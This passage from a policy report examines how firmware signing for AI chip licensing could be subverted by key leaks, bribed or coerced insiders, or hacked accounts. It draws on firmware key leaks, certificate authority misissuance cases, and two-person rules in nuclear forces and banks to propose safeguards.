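The LCFC leak may also have involved an insider. In the autumn of 2022, a user called LCFCASD posted six gigabytes of firmware material for Lenovo machines on GitHub, including five Boot Guard keys. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, count 47 affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, and say it is still unclear whether the user acted maliciously or by mistake.

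MSI, a Taiwanese PC maker, lost its signing keys to theft. A ransomware group called Money Message took 1.5 terabytes of data in the spring of 2023 and asked for $4 million, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. MSI evidently didn't pay, and the group published the data. It included 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products, and four Boot Guard keys, which affected 116. (The security company Binarly had earlier put the second figure at 166.) Intel replied, in Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs*, that PC makers generate these keys and that Intel does not sign with them. Intel's own keys were therefore not leaked, but the affected PCs were still at risk. Binarly warns in *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) that revoking such a key can take years, or may be impossible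 by design.

PKfail began with test keys that AMI, a firmware supplier, gave to PC makers for development. The certificate's name included the words "DO NOT TRUST", but manufacturers shipped PCs with the test keys anyway. In December 2022, somebody working for several manufacturers put the private half of one key on GitHub, protected by a four-character password. Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) quotes a press report that puts the number of affected models at more than 200. According to CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature*, manufacturers are supposed to create the platform key in an HSM, but no software check kept test keys out of finished products. Owners can replace the key with a firmware update or a tool from Microsoft and its partners. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected models among devices released in early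 2025.

Researchers found that Clevo, a laptop manufacturer, had included two secret Boot Guard keys in a firmware update that anyone could download. They also describe Supermicro servers whose management controller (a small computer that supervises the main one) starts from code signed with a key marked as a test key. That key hasn't leaked, and Supermicro says it guards the key as closely as a production key. Supermicro is a major seller of AI servers, so poor key management isn't limited to laptop makers.

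PC makers may be a poor guide to how Nvidia looks after its firmware key. Their keys turned up in source-code archives and update packages because someone had stored them as ordinary files, and a key that never leaves an HSM cannot leak that way. The PC cases also make a leak look easier to fix than it would be for AI chips, because a PC's owner is usually the victim and wants the update that replaces a leaked key, whereas a chip smuggler would refuse it.

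### A stolen key and a recruited signer

None of these leaks is a confirmed case of a bribed signer, but we can infer little from that about how often bribery happens, because a recruited signer leaves much less evidence than a key thief. A thief with a copied key can sign anything, anywhere, as often as they like, without going through the owner's approval process. Those signatures won't appear in the owner's log, so anyone who finds a suspicious file can check whether the company has a record of signing it. Once the owner knows about the theft, it can replace the key if the hardware allows it.

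When an outsider recruits someone with signing authority, the key stays in the HSM. The employee signs with the usual equipment under their own name, and the log entry looks like any other unless someone compares it with what the company meant to approve. Replacing the key doesn't help if the same person can sign with the new one. But the outsider can get signatures only while the employee is willing and still has access, and requiring a second person to approve each signature can block the unauthorized ones.

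Criminals have used both a stolen key and a vendor's own signing process to get the same program signed. Sophos traced eleven versions of the driver that shut down security software. One was signed with Nvidia's stolen key, and seven carried genuine signatures from Microsoft, whose key was never stolen. Microsoft's hardware program is supposed to screen drivers before signing them, and Sophos could not say how the criminals got the malware through. The most likely explanation is deception.

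A hijacked account falls in between. If an attacker logs in as a release engineer and sends a file to the HSM, the key is safe and the log records a routine signature, but the engineer knows nothing about it. Requiring a second approver also helps here, unless the attacker has taken over that person's account too.

If chipmakers keep their signing keys in HSMs, as they should, outsiders who want a signature will have more reason to look for someone who can request one.

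### Recruitment in 2025

Public reports of criminals paying or courting employees continued after Lapsus$ went quiet, and the sums varied enormously.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer records. It said 69,461 customers were affected and estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. The criminals demanded $20 million, but Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest. A lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed some of the agents, alleges that one of them charged $200 for each photograph of a customer's record. The agents could look at accounts but couldn't move money, so they were more like a licensing clerk who can read applications than one who can approve them.

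In Brazil that same summer, thieves took at least 541 million reais, roughly $100 million, from a single client of C&M Software, which connects smaller banks to the central bank's payment system. Police in São Paulo said that a C&M technician sold his login for 5,000 reais, then took another 10,000 to run commands for the thieves, about $2,800 in all. The thieves stole about 36,000 reais for every real paid in bribes, whereas AT&T lost about $200 for every dollar. Bribes evidently depend more on what the employee will accept than on what the access is worth, and a badly paid technician may accept very little. The staff who process license applications might be in a similar position.

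In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike said it had dismissed an employee for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. Hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had posted the images and claimed to have agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. That figure comes only from the hackers, who had a reason to advertise that they pay well. CrowdStrike said nobody had breached its systems.

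In September 2025, the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, described an attempt to recruit him. Someone claiming to represent the Medusa ransomware group offered him 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his work laptop, then raised the share to 25 percent and offered half a bitcoin, about $55,000, as a deposit. Tidy kept the conversation going while he consulted his editors. The recruiter lost patience, and Tidy's phone filled with login prompts, a tactic Lapsus$ had also used. The BBC cut off his access as a precaution. Offering an insider a share of the proceeds is dangerous for a chip licensing scheme because the bribe grows with the value of the license and the smuggler needs little money in advance.

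Recruiters seem to have only a rough idea of what access their targets have, since a news reporter is an odd choice for breaking into a broadcaster's network. Each attempt takes almost no effort, and employers have many chances to hear about these approaches if staff feel safe reporting them.

### Threats and kidnapping

There is no public case of a kidnapping to get firmware signed. The closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone who knows a secret key can transfer the money it controls, usually irreversibly.

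In January 2025, kidnappers seized David Balland and his partner from his home in central France. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. Police freed Balland the next day and found his partner a day later. In May, kidnappers in Paris seized the father of a man who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency and cut off one of the father's fingers before police rescued him. The same month, an Italian man escaped from a Manhattan townhouse where, prosecutors say, two men had tortured him for weeks to get the password to his bitcoin. The defendants pleaded not guilty.

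In both French cases, the kidnappers pressured someone other than their captive. This matters for signing because an engineer whose child has been kidnapped can still go to work, pass every identity check and sign a file. The engineer might look nervous, but the log would show nothing unusual. Attackers may not even need a kidnapping. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard of criminals in Lapsus$'s wider circle who reported false emergencies to send armed police to the homes of security staff and their families.

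Chip signing is in some ways a less convenient target than a cryptocurrency wallet. The proceeds don't arrive within minutes, and a regulator that learns of the threat can refuse to renew the licenses. But once a smuggler has a copy of an altered firmware image, the chipmaker can't take it back, much as a bitcoin transfer can't be reversed. A government that wanted such an image could also keep threatening an insider's family for months, which ordinary kidnappers can rarely do.

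A rule that requires several people to sign, ideally in different cities, would force attackers to threaten all of them at once. But the rule deters attacks on signers only if attackers know about it, so a chipmaker has good reason to publicize the rule while keeping the signers' names private.

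## What happened when certificate authority staff issued certificates they should not have?

Certificate authorities (CAs) vouch for the identity of websites. They are the best-documented comparison for chip signing because a fairly small number of organizations can sign statements that billions of devices accept, and browser makers expect them to explain their mistakes in public.

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed file stating which public key belongs to that web address. The browser checks that a certificate authority (CA) on its built-in list of trusted CAs signed the certificate. Before signing, the CA should confirm that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking them to put a particular file on the site. An attacker who has a certificate for google.com and the matching private key, and who can intercept a user's traffic, can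 pose as Google and read the user's password. Like an AI chip, the browser can't check whether the people behind a valid signature followed the rules.

### Symantec's test certificates

On September 14, 2015, Thawte, a certificate authority brand owned by the security company Symantec, signed a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google had found the certificate in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public, tamper-evident records of certificates. The certificate was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think anyone had misused it.

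Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) explains that quality-assurance staff were testing a product feature with a tool that created a key pair, requested a certificate for the public key and destroyed the private key. If the tool worked as Symantec described, nobody could have used the certificates to impersonate a site. Policy allowed staff to request test certificates only for domains that Symantec owned, but the tool accepted any domain.

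Symantec had a separate authentication team to approve certificate requests, and that team should have caught the improper ones. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* quotes a later version of the report, which says that some testers could bypass the team by using old tools. The team also "did not consistently follow all verification steps" for requests from colleagues, and some of its members requested test certificates themselves.

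Symantec dismissed three employees and blamed individuals who had broken its policies, but that explanation soon looked incomplete. The company had reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995 and reported 23 improper ones, including six for Google's domains and seven for those of the browser maker Opera. Google then found several more in the public logs with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec reopened its investigation and reported another 164 certificates for domains belonging to 76 owners, plus 2,548 for domains that nobody had registered.

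Even these figures were unreliable. In the discussion that followed Wilson (2015), in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, Rob Stradling of Comodo, a rival CA, counted 184 certificates in a list that was supposed to contain 164. He also found that some of them had been in use on public websites, and Symantec eventually replied that those were properly issued. Symantec evidently had trouble telling its test certificates from its customers' real ones. Mozilla dates the improper testing to April 2009 and concludes it seems to have been common practice, so dismissing three people could hardly have fixed it.

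Symantec added a software check on the domains in test certificates. Wilson reports in *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs* that the check at first ran after signing, so a few more improper certificates got through before the company moved the check ahead of signing. Auditors also found that unauthorized employees could issue certificates, that nobody had properly reviewed the system logs, and that some background checks were out of date. Symantec removed the last of the unauthorized access in June 2016, nine months after discovering the problem.

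### Partners who overrode the warnings

On January 19, 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer reported more suspicious Symantec certificates. The investigation confirmed 127 improper ones, the oldest from January 2010. All of them came from CrossCert, a South Korean company that was one of four partners Symantec had let check applicants and issue certificates in its name.

Symantec's software flagged any order containing the word "test", and CrossCert's staff needed a manager to override the flag before they could issue the certificate. Symantec (2017) found that CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags without asking what they meant. The managers had a commercial reason to do so, because at least 93 of the certificates belonged to a new service that let customers try a certificate before buying one. Three other certificates were not flagged because they contained "example" instead of "test".

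Mozilla notes that Symantec had no process for reviewing the log of overrides. Symantec relied on annual audits of its partners, and CrossCert had passed its latest one. But CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. After the 2015 incident, Symantec had promised to require senior approval to use its test tools. That safeguard covered only Symantec's own staff, because the partners issued certificates through a different system.

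Test certificates were common at other CAs too. Jeremy (2017), in *Test Certificates*, found 663 certificates from many CAs with "test" in the identity field, though the label alone doesn't make a certificate improper.

The browser makers decided to stop trusting Symantec's old systems. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) cites "a continuing pattern of issues" and says Symantec had known for some time about security deficiencies at its partners. Symantec sold the business to another CA, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it. Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and began rejecting the rest that October, 21 months after Ayer's report. The delay gave websites time to replace their certificates, and Google introduced even the last step gradually to limit how many sites stopped working, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*.

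### An intruder at DigiNotar

The breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, shows what can happen when staff leave a signing device switched on, although no insider seems to have been involved. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) traced an outside intruder who entered the company's web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the CA servers on July 1 and signed the first rogue certificate on July 10. The intruder compromised all eight CA servers. *CIO* reported that they belonged to the same Windows domain, so one administrator's login worked on all of them.

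DigiNotar kept its keys in an HSM, and employees activated them with smart cards. The company had no record of when keys were activated, but some of the servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which required an active key. The HSM would sign whatever those servers sent it, so the intruder didn't need to steal a key or recruit a card holder.

On July 19, staff repaired a broken routine check that compared issued certificates with the company's office records, and it immediately showed that the two did not match. DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it could find but missed one for Google's domains, which attackers then used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. On August 28, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed because it had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates.

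The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which were stored on the compromised servers. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20, just over three weeks after the Gmail user's post.

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices look up websites through 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists 12 certificates for that address that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina counts 13, probably because it includes one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle.

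Fina's staff had entered the addresses as test data. *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, the CA's own account by Perincic, says that Fina's procedure for test certificates did not specify which values were acceptable, and that its internal audits sampled customers' certificates but not test certificates. Fina blames staff turnover and poor training for some of these gaps. It says it destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare cannot verify this.

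The certificates were in public logs, but 18 months passed before anyone reported them. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) brought them to wider attention on September 3, 2025. Cloudflare helps run the logging system and offers its customers alerts about suspicious certificates, but its own alerts did not cover IP addresses. It had also mishandled two warnings from outsiders earlier that week. The potential damage was limited because Chrome, Apple, Android and Firefox did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did.

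### Management decisions and bribes

Sometimes management decides to break the rules. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. WoSign's majority owner said it would replace the chief executive, who had approved the practice. A second signer who worked for that chief executive would probably not have prevented the backdating.

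These incidents are good evidence about carelessness, commercial pressure and hacking. None involved a proven bribe, but they are weak evidence about how often outsiders corrupt signing staff, because public incident reports focus on which rules a CA broke, and a bribed employee could pass off an improper certificate as a test. Google seems to have considered this risk in 2015, when it told Symantec to have outside auditors check whether employees could use the test tool to get certificates for keys they controlled.

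An attacker also gains less from bribing a CA employee than a smuggler would from bribing a licensing official. An improper chip license would work without any further attack, but a false certificate is of little use to someone who can't intercept traffic. Most browsers also now accept a certificate only with proof that it is in public logs, where the owner of the impersonated site may see it.

### What the rules require of staff

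The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers vote on common standards, publishes the Baseline Requirements. A CA that breaks them risks losing the browsers' trust. Four of the rules deal with staff and keys:

- Only people in "trusted roles" may back up, store or recover a CA's private key, and they must do so under at least dual control in a physically secure place.
- A CA must create its root key, the master key at the top of its system, from a written script, with more than one person in control. An auditor must witness the session or review a recording of it.
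- A CA must verify the identity and trustworthiness of anyone who will take part in managing certificates. Employees who check applicants' information must be trained and pass an exam.
- At least every quarter, a CA must check a random sample of 3 percent or more of the certificates it has issued.

Dual control here protects the key from theft or loss, but it doesn't apply to each signature. Even for a root key, the rules require only that one authorized person deliberately give the command to sign. CAs sign everyday certificates with other keys, and their servers request those signatures automatically. Daniel McCarney, commenting on Perincic's account, noted that some CAs issue more than 10 million certificates a day, far too many for people to approve one by one.

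The forum has a stricter rule for Extended Validation certificates, for which the CA also investigates the organization behind the website. No one person may both validate the application and authorize the certificate. This rule already existed in 2015, but it didn't stop Symantec from issuing the google.com certificate, which was an Extended Validation certificate, because Symantec's reviewers weren't doing the checks that would have given them a reason to refuse.

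| Case | Improper certificates found | Time to discovery | Who found them | Would today's rules have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2015 | 187 for registered domains and 2,548 for unregistered ones, by its own count | 4 days for google.com, up to 6 years for others | Google | Only if staff had obeyed them |
| CrossCert, 2017 | 127 | Up to 7 years | An outside researcher | Partly |
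| DigiNotar, 2011 | At least 531 | 9 days internally, 7 weeks publicly | Its own staff, then a Gmail user | Not by the rules on staff |
| Fina, 2025 | 13 | 18 months | Outside researchers | Only if staff had obeyed them |

A later rule change would have stopped some of CrossCert's certificates. CAs may no longer let partners check who controls a domain, so CrossCert could not have approved domains that neither it nor its customers owned. But partners may still check an organization's identity, and many of the certificates just gave "test" as the organization's name.

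Since March 2025, the rules have also required software to check the format of every certificate before it is signed. Five of the 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 were issued after that deadline. Fina admitted that it had no such check, because its CA software could not output a certificate for testing before signing it. But the check might not have helped, since 1.1.1.1 is a well-formed address and a format check doesn't show who controls it. Comparing the request with a list of addresses that Fina was allowed to use for tests would have worked better.

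A similar check could stop some improper chip licenses. The HSM could refuse to sign a license unless the chip's identity appeared on a list that the signing staff could not edit. A corrupt official could still add smuggled chips to that list, but the person requesting a license could no longer rely on a colleague to approve an unlisted chip.

### How far the comparison holds

The problems with test certificates probably carry over to chip signing. Engineers at a chipmaker need to test unfinished firmware on real hardware, and some of that firmware presumably has security checks turned off. If they sign it with the same key as public releases, every test image could be used to get around licensing. The chipmaker can avoid this by using a separate test key that only development chips accept, as long as it doesn't repeat the PKfail mistake.

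Firmware should be easier to control than certificates in one respect. A chipmaker signs far fewer firmware releases than a large CA signs certificates, so several people can examine each one. License files are more like certificates, because a single batch could contain thousands.

Unauthorized chip licenses would be harder to detect. Google had a strong reason to look for certificates in its own name, but the holder of an unauthorized license has no reason to complain. An honest customer might complain if an official had added smuggled chips to its application, but only if the customer could see every license issued in its name. Otherwise, the regulator would have to search for improper licenses itself. Cloudflare's experience suggests that publishing a log would not be enough, since a skilled company with a direct interest in finding improper certificates missed 12 of them over 18 months.

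Browsers can also make logging compulsory by rejecting certificates that lack proof of logging. Chip firmware could likewise reject licenses without such proof, though only on chips running unaltered firmware.

The biggest difference is that CAs depend on browser makers, separate companies that can drop them. Google stopped recognizing CNNIC, the Chinese government's CA, in April 2015. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs* explains that an Egyptian firm approved by CNNIC had issued unauthorized certificates for Google domains. Chrome and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large CA, in November 2024 because of its compliance record. Browser makers also act over technical requirements. In Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish CA accepts that Chrome will phase out its root key because the CA can't adapt its system to a new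 rule.

A chipmaker is in effect both the CA and the browser, because it signs the firmware and designs the chip that checks the signature. Customers can buy from a competitor next time, and a government can fine the company or delay its exports, but neither can make the chips already in data centers stop accepting the company's key.

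## What do the two-person rules of nuclear forces and banks require, and where have they failed?

Certificate authorities require two people to handle a root key, but their servers sign everyday certificates unattended. Nuclear forces and banks apply two-person rules even to routine work, such as repairing a missile or sending a payment. They have done so for decades, leaving a record of how people get around the rules or stop following them.

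### Nobody alone with a weapon

The US Air Force calls two-person integrity the two-person concept. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets five conditions for each team member. Members must be certified under a personnel reliability program, which screens and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons. They must know the task's safety and security requirements, have completed the training, and have orders to do this particular job. They must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and anyone who notices one must step in immediately.

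The last condition excludes a second person who is merely present. In a signing room, it would exclude a security guard or office manager who had a smart card but couldn't tell a proper release from an improper one.

Nobody may be alone in a "no-lone zone", an area that gives access to a weapon or one of its critical components. The person controlling the entrance can't count as the second person inside. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a visitor who doesn't qualify needs two escorts. The Air Force allows someone to use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved if nothing sensitive is within reach.

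A violation occurs when a lone person has had an opportunity to tamper, even if they didn't take it. If staff store a critical component improperly and investigators can't rule out tampering, the component loses its certification. A chipmaker following the same principle would treat ten unsupervised minutes with an HSM as a security incident, even if the log contained no signatures, and would stop using the device until someone had checked it. Since that could delay a release, managers would be tempted to assume nothing had happened.

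The Air Force also keeps people off any team that might reach a weapon if they have "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how to defeat a weapon's safeguards. The equivalent for chips would be to keep engineers who know of unpatched flaws in secure boot away from the signing equipment. But those engineers may also be the best at recognizing malicious firmware, and a small company might not have enough experts to fill both roles.

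When no team is present, the Air Force relies on locks and alarms. One approved way to store critical components uses two padlocks that no one can open alone, plus motion and door detectors that report to a staffed location elsewhere. During some maintenance, crews seal a door with a numbered wire loop and confirm the number with someone off-site. They receive the seals daily and can't keep spares at the site, which makes it harder to break a seal and replace it unnoticed.

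A chipmaker could store its HSM smart cards in numbered bags on the same principle, but it shouldn't trust the bags too much. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) cite a study of 120 types of seal. The researchers could defeat every type in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection revealing it.

### Two keys and a code

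The two officers in a missile launch crew must each turn a key. As The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains, the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. For an immediate launch, a second crew in another underground launch center has to turn its keys too.

The keys prevent one officer from launching alone, but officers could still agree to launch without orders, so they also need a code that they receive only with a launch order. Other nuclear weapons have a similar coded lock called a permissive action link. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, nobody can arm or fire these weapons until someone enters an authorized code.

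A signing room that requires two smart cards has an equivalent of the launch keys but not of the launch code, so two engineers who collude can sign a malicious image. The chipmaker could prevent this by programming the HSM to sign only hashes that a separate release board or a regulator has already approved with its own key.

The separation works only if the operators don't know the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. A release board that left its approval key on a server the signing engineers managed would make much the same mistake.

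### Cipher keys and duress signals

The military's rules for cipher keys are a closer match to chip signing, because someone can copy a key without removing it. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling key lists to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. A custodian alone with such a list could photograph it and put it back, leaving nothing missing.

*Two-Person Integrity*, a military training text, requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone handles this material. The safe that holds it has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. The U.S. Air Force applies the rule to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them.

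An HSM that requires two cards does electronically much of what the two-lock safe does. But the company still has to store the cards, their PINs and the backup copies of the key, and the two-card requirement accomplishes nothing if both cards are in the same drawer.

Guards and bank staff also use duress signals to report that someone is threatening them. The signal may be an innocent-sounding phrase, or a special PIN that seems to work normally but silently raises an alarm. If someone entered a duress PIN in a signing room, it would be better for the HSM to imitate an ordinary fault or begin a waiting period while it alerted someone elsewhere than to return a fake signature, which the attacker could check against the public key within seconds. A licensing office could also issue a genuine license for a few days and then refuse to renew it, but firmware has no such short-lived version.

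In December 2004, a gang stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Bunn and Sagan describe how the robbers came to the managers' homes dressed as police and took their families hostage. The managers went to work the next day and then helped the gang take the money. (Prosecutors later charged one of them with being a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.) The managers had hours to raise an alarm, but a duress signal is useful only if the person under threat trusts that the response won't get their family killed.

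### How banks divide the work

Banks have long used dual control for vaults, and they also use it for the encryption keys that protect card PINs. They add split knowledge for those keys, so each custodian has a number that reveals nothing about the key by itself.

For example, suppose the key is 1011 in binary. One custodian gets a random number, 0110, and the other gets 1101. The HSM compares the two digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1011. Either custodian alone would still have to consider all 16 possible keys. If the bank had cut the key in half, each custodian would have only four keys to try. A chipmaker could protect the key that encrypts its HSM backups the same way.

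Banks use a form of separation of duties called maker-checker for payments. One employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) approves it, and the software doesn't let one login do both. In a licensing office, a clerk would enter the application and a second official would approve it. The second official should see the applicant's original documents, because a clerk who wants to add smuggled chips could write a reassuring summary.

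Banks also make employees take leave. US bank regulators advise that people in sensitive jobs be away for at least two consecutive weeks a year, without remote access, while someone else does their work. This exposes frauds that need daily upkeep. A teller who steals one customer's deposit may cover the gap with the next customer's money, and must then cover that gap too. A replacement who doesn't know about the theft will soon find an account that doesn't add up. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, took only four days off in 2007.

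Compulsory leave would help a licensing office more than a firmware team. An official who approves smuggled chips every month must be present for each renewal, and a replacement might ask why 500 chips have no proper paperwork. The leave would have to cover a renewal date, since a two-week absence can fall between monthly renewals. An engineer who has signed one malicious firmware image has nothing to maintain, so leave is less likely to expose them.

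### How false guarantees got through at Punjab National Bank

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, disclosed about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions at one branch in Mumbai. Later estimates exceeded $2 billion. Employees had issued guarantees for companies belonging to the jewelers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi, and overseas branches of other Indian banks relied on these guarantees to lend the companies money.

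An employee issuing a proper guarantee at Punjab National Bank would check the customer's credit limit, take collateral, record the guarantee in the bank's main ledger and send a message to the lender over SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment instructions. One person had to enter each SWIFT message and another had to approve it. Indian investigators allege that a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, and a junior clerk, Manoj Kharat, worked together to send the messages and left the guarantees out of the ledger. The bank had not connected the two systems, so no software detected the missing entries. The lenders received authentic messages from the bank, much as a chip receives a valid signature.

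The fraud depended on issuing new guarantees to pay off the loans behind the old ones. Shetty stayed in the same job for about seven years, despite a policy of rotating staff, and retired in May 2017. When the companies asked for more guarantees in January 2018, his successors demanded full collateral. The companies replied that they had never needed it before, but staff found no record of the earlier guarantees in the ledger. If the bank had required Shetty to take two weeks of leave, the scheme might have been exposed years earlier.

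Reuters reported in June 2018 that an internal investigation had found failings by 54 employees, including auditors. India's central bank said it had warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016. After the fraud, it ordered them to connect SWIFT to their ledgers.

The maker-checker rule was weak here because the junior employee worked for the person he was supposed to check, and because two employees working together could use their logins to send a guarantee that was not recorded in the bank's books. A chipmaker would have the same problem if its engineers could send a hash directly to the HSM. The HSM should accept requests only from the system that records approvals, and someone outside the signing team should compare the HSM's records with that system's every day.

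### Six warheads that nobody noticed

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached 12 cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and wanted them moved to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with dummy warheads, but six still had nuclear warheads.

The bomber carried the missiles on two racks of six. Planners had substituted one rack for another, but some of the airmen worked from an outdated schedule. The crew that collected the missiles from storage did not inspect them properly, and the control center failed to check its records, which would have shown the mistake. Before takeoff, the bomber's navigator looked only at the rack with the dummy warheads. The aircraft spent the night at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next morning. It stood there for hours before an airman noticed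 the nuclear warheads, about 36 hours after the missiles were loaded.

The airmen worked in teams, but having a second person present did not help. They skipped the nuclear precautions because they believed they were handling dummies, and each group assumed that the one before it had checked. Two engineers could similarly sign a production release, or an image that an insider has mislabeled, because they both think it is a test image.

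PKfail showed that a warning label is not enough to keep a test key from being used as a real one. The Air Force requires training seals that nobody could confuse with real ones. A chipmaker with a separate test key can go further by keeping it on a different HSM in a different room.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), took about 1.5 million sensitive documents in 2012 and 2013. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, responded with a "two-man rule". According to LXer, a system administrator would need another administrator present to access or move key information, and Alexander said there were some 15,000 sites to fix.

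In June 2015, the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of 40 new security measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40. The NSA had carried out two of the seven effectively and partly carried out another two, including two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. It had not carried out the other three effectively.

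The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. An administrator who had entered the room properly could reach equipment that should have been behind another lock. The NSA had also set out to reduce the number of people with special access to its systems, but the number then rose. The agency couldn't document how many there had been because it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to track them.

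The Department of Defense Inspector General blamed the lack of a plan for measuring whether each step was complete. A senior NSA official said the agency had been more concerned with acting than with first assessing specific risks. The NSA saw its rapid progress as good news and pointed out that no measure can eliminate the threat. Government Executive (2017) reported the findings when the Defense Department released a redacted report in June 2017. The redactions make it hard to judge how serious the gaps were.

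The NSA's gaps in two-person control persisted after Snowden's leaks. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency's inspector general had found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person access controls. *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) describes the same finding more than eight years after the leaks. A regulator should check a chipmaker's claim of two-person signing by asking to see one person try to sign alone.

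### Can more people make a system less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons at length.

One problem is that an added safeguard can cause the others to fail. An extra engine can keep an airplane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Boeing calculated that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more. An extra guard may likewise turn out to be an attacker. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards conspired to kill her and shot her dead. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

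Sagan also describes "social shirking", where people become less careful because they expect someone else to do the work. Finally, he warns that people take bigger risks when they believe they have a backup. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from closing in time. They approved the launch partly because there was a second seal behind it, but the cold had stiffened both.

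Bunn (2004) replies in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's results depend on the numbers he assumed. In one of Sagan's models, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard makes the others 5 percent less effective, protection rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No published data settle which assumption is closer to the truth. Bunn adds that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, and that Russia uses a three-person rule for guarding its nuclear weapons. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared causes of failure, but its results also depend on its assumptions.

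Sagan's warning about disloyal guards applies less to signers, because one armed guard can do harm alone, while a required co-signer can only sign or refuse. Requiring another signer therefore doesn't make a bad signature easier to get, unless the company also gives that person administrator access to the HSM. Adding eligible signers without requiring more signatures does make it easier, because a briber has more people to choose from.

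Two-person control can still fail when both signers depend on the same computers. In 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank used stolen logins that could both create and approve SWIFT messages, and took $81 million. Likewise, two signers who read the same compromised approval page would both see a false description of the file they were signing.

Social shirking seems the most likely of Sagan's problems in a signing room. Because reading a firmware change takes hours but tapping a card to approve it takes a second, each signer can assume that the other did the reading. One remedy is to give them different work, so that one compares the hash with the approved release while the other checks who approved it and why. Another of Sagan's problems, the temptation to take bigger risks, would affect managers, who may issue licenses that last longer or stop reading the logs because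 they trust the two-person rule.

### Are these only failures of execution?

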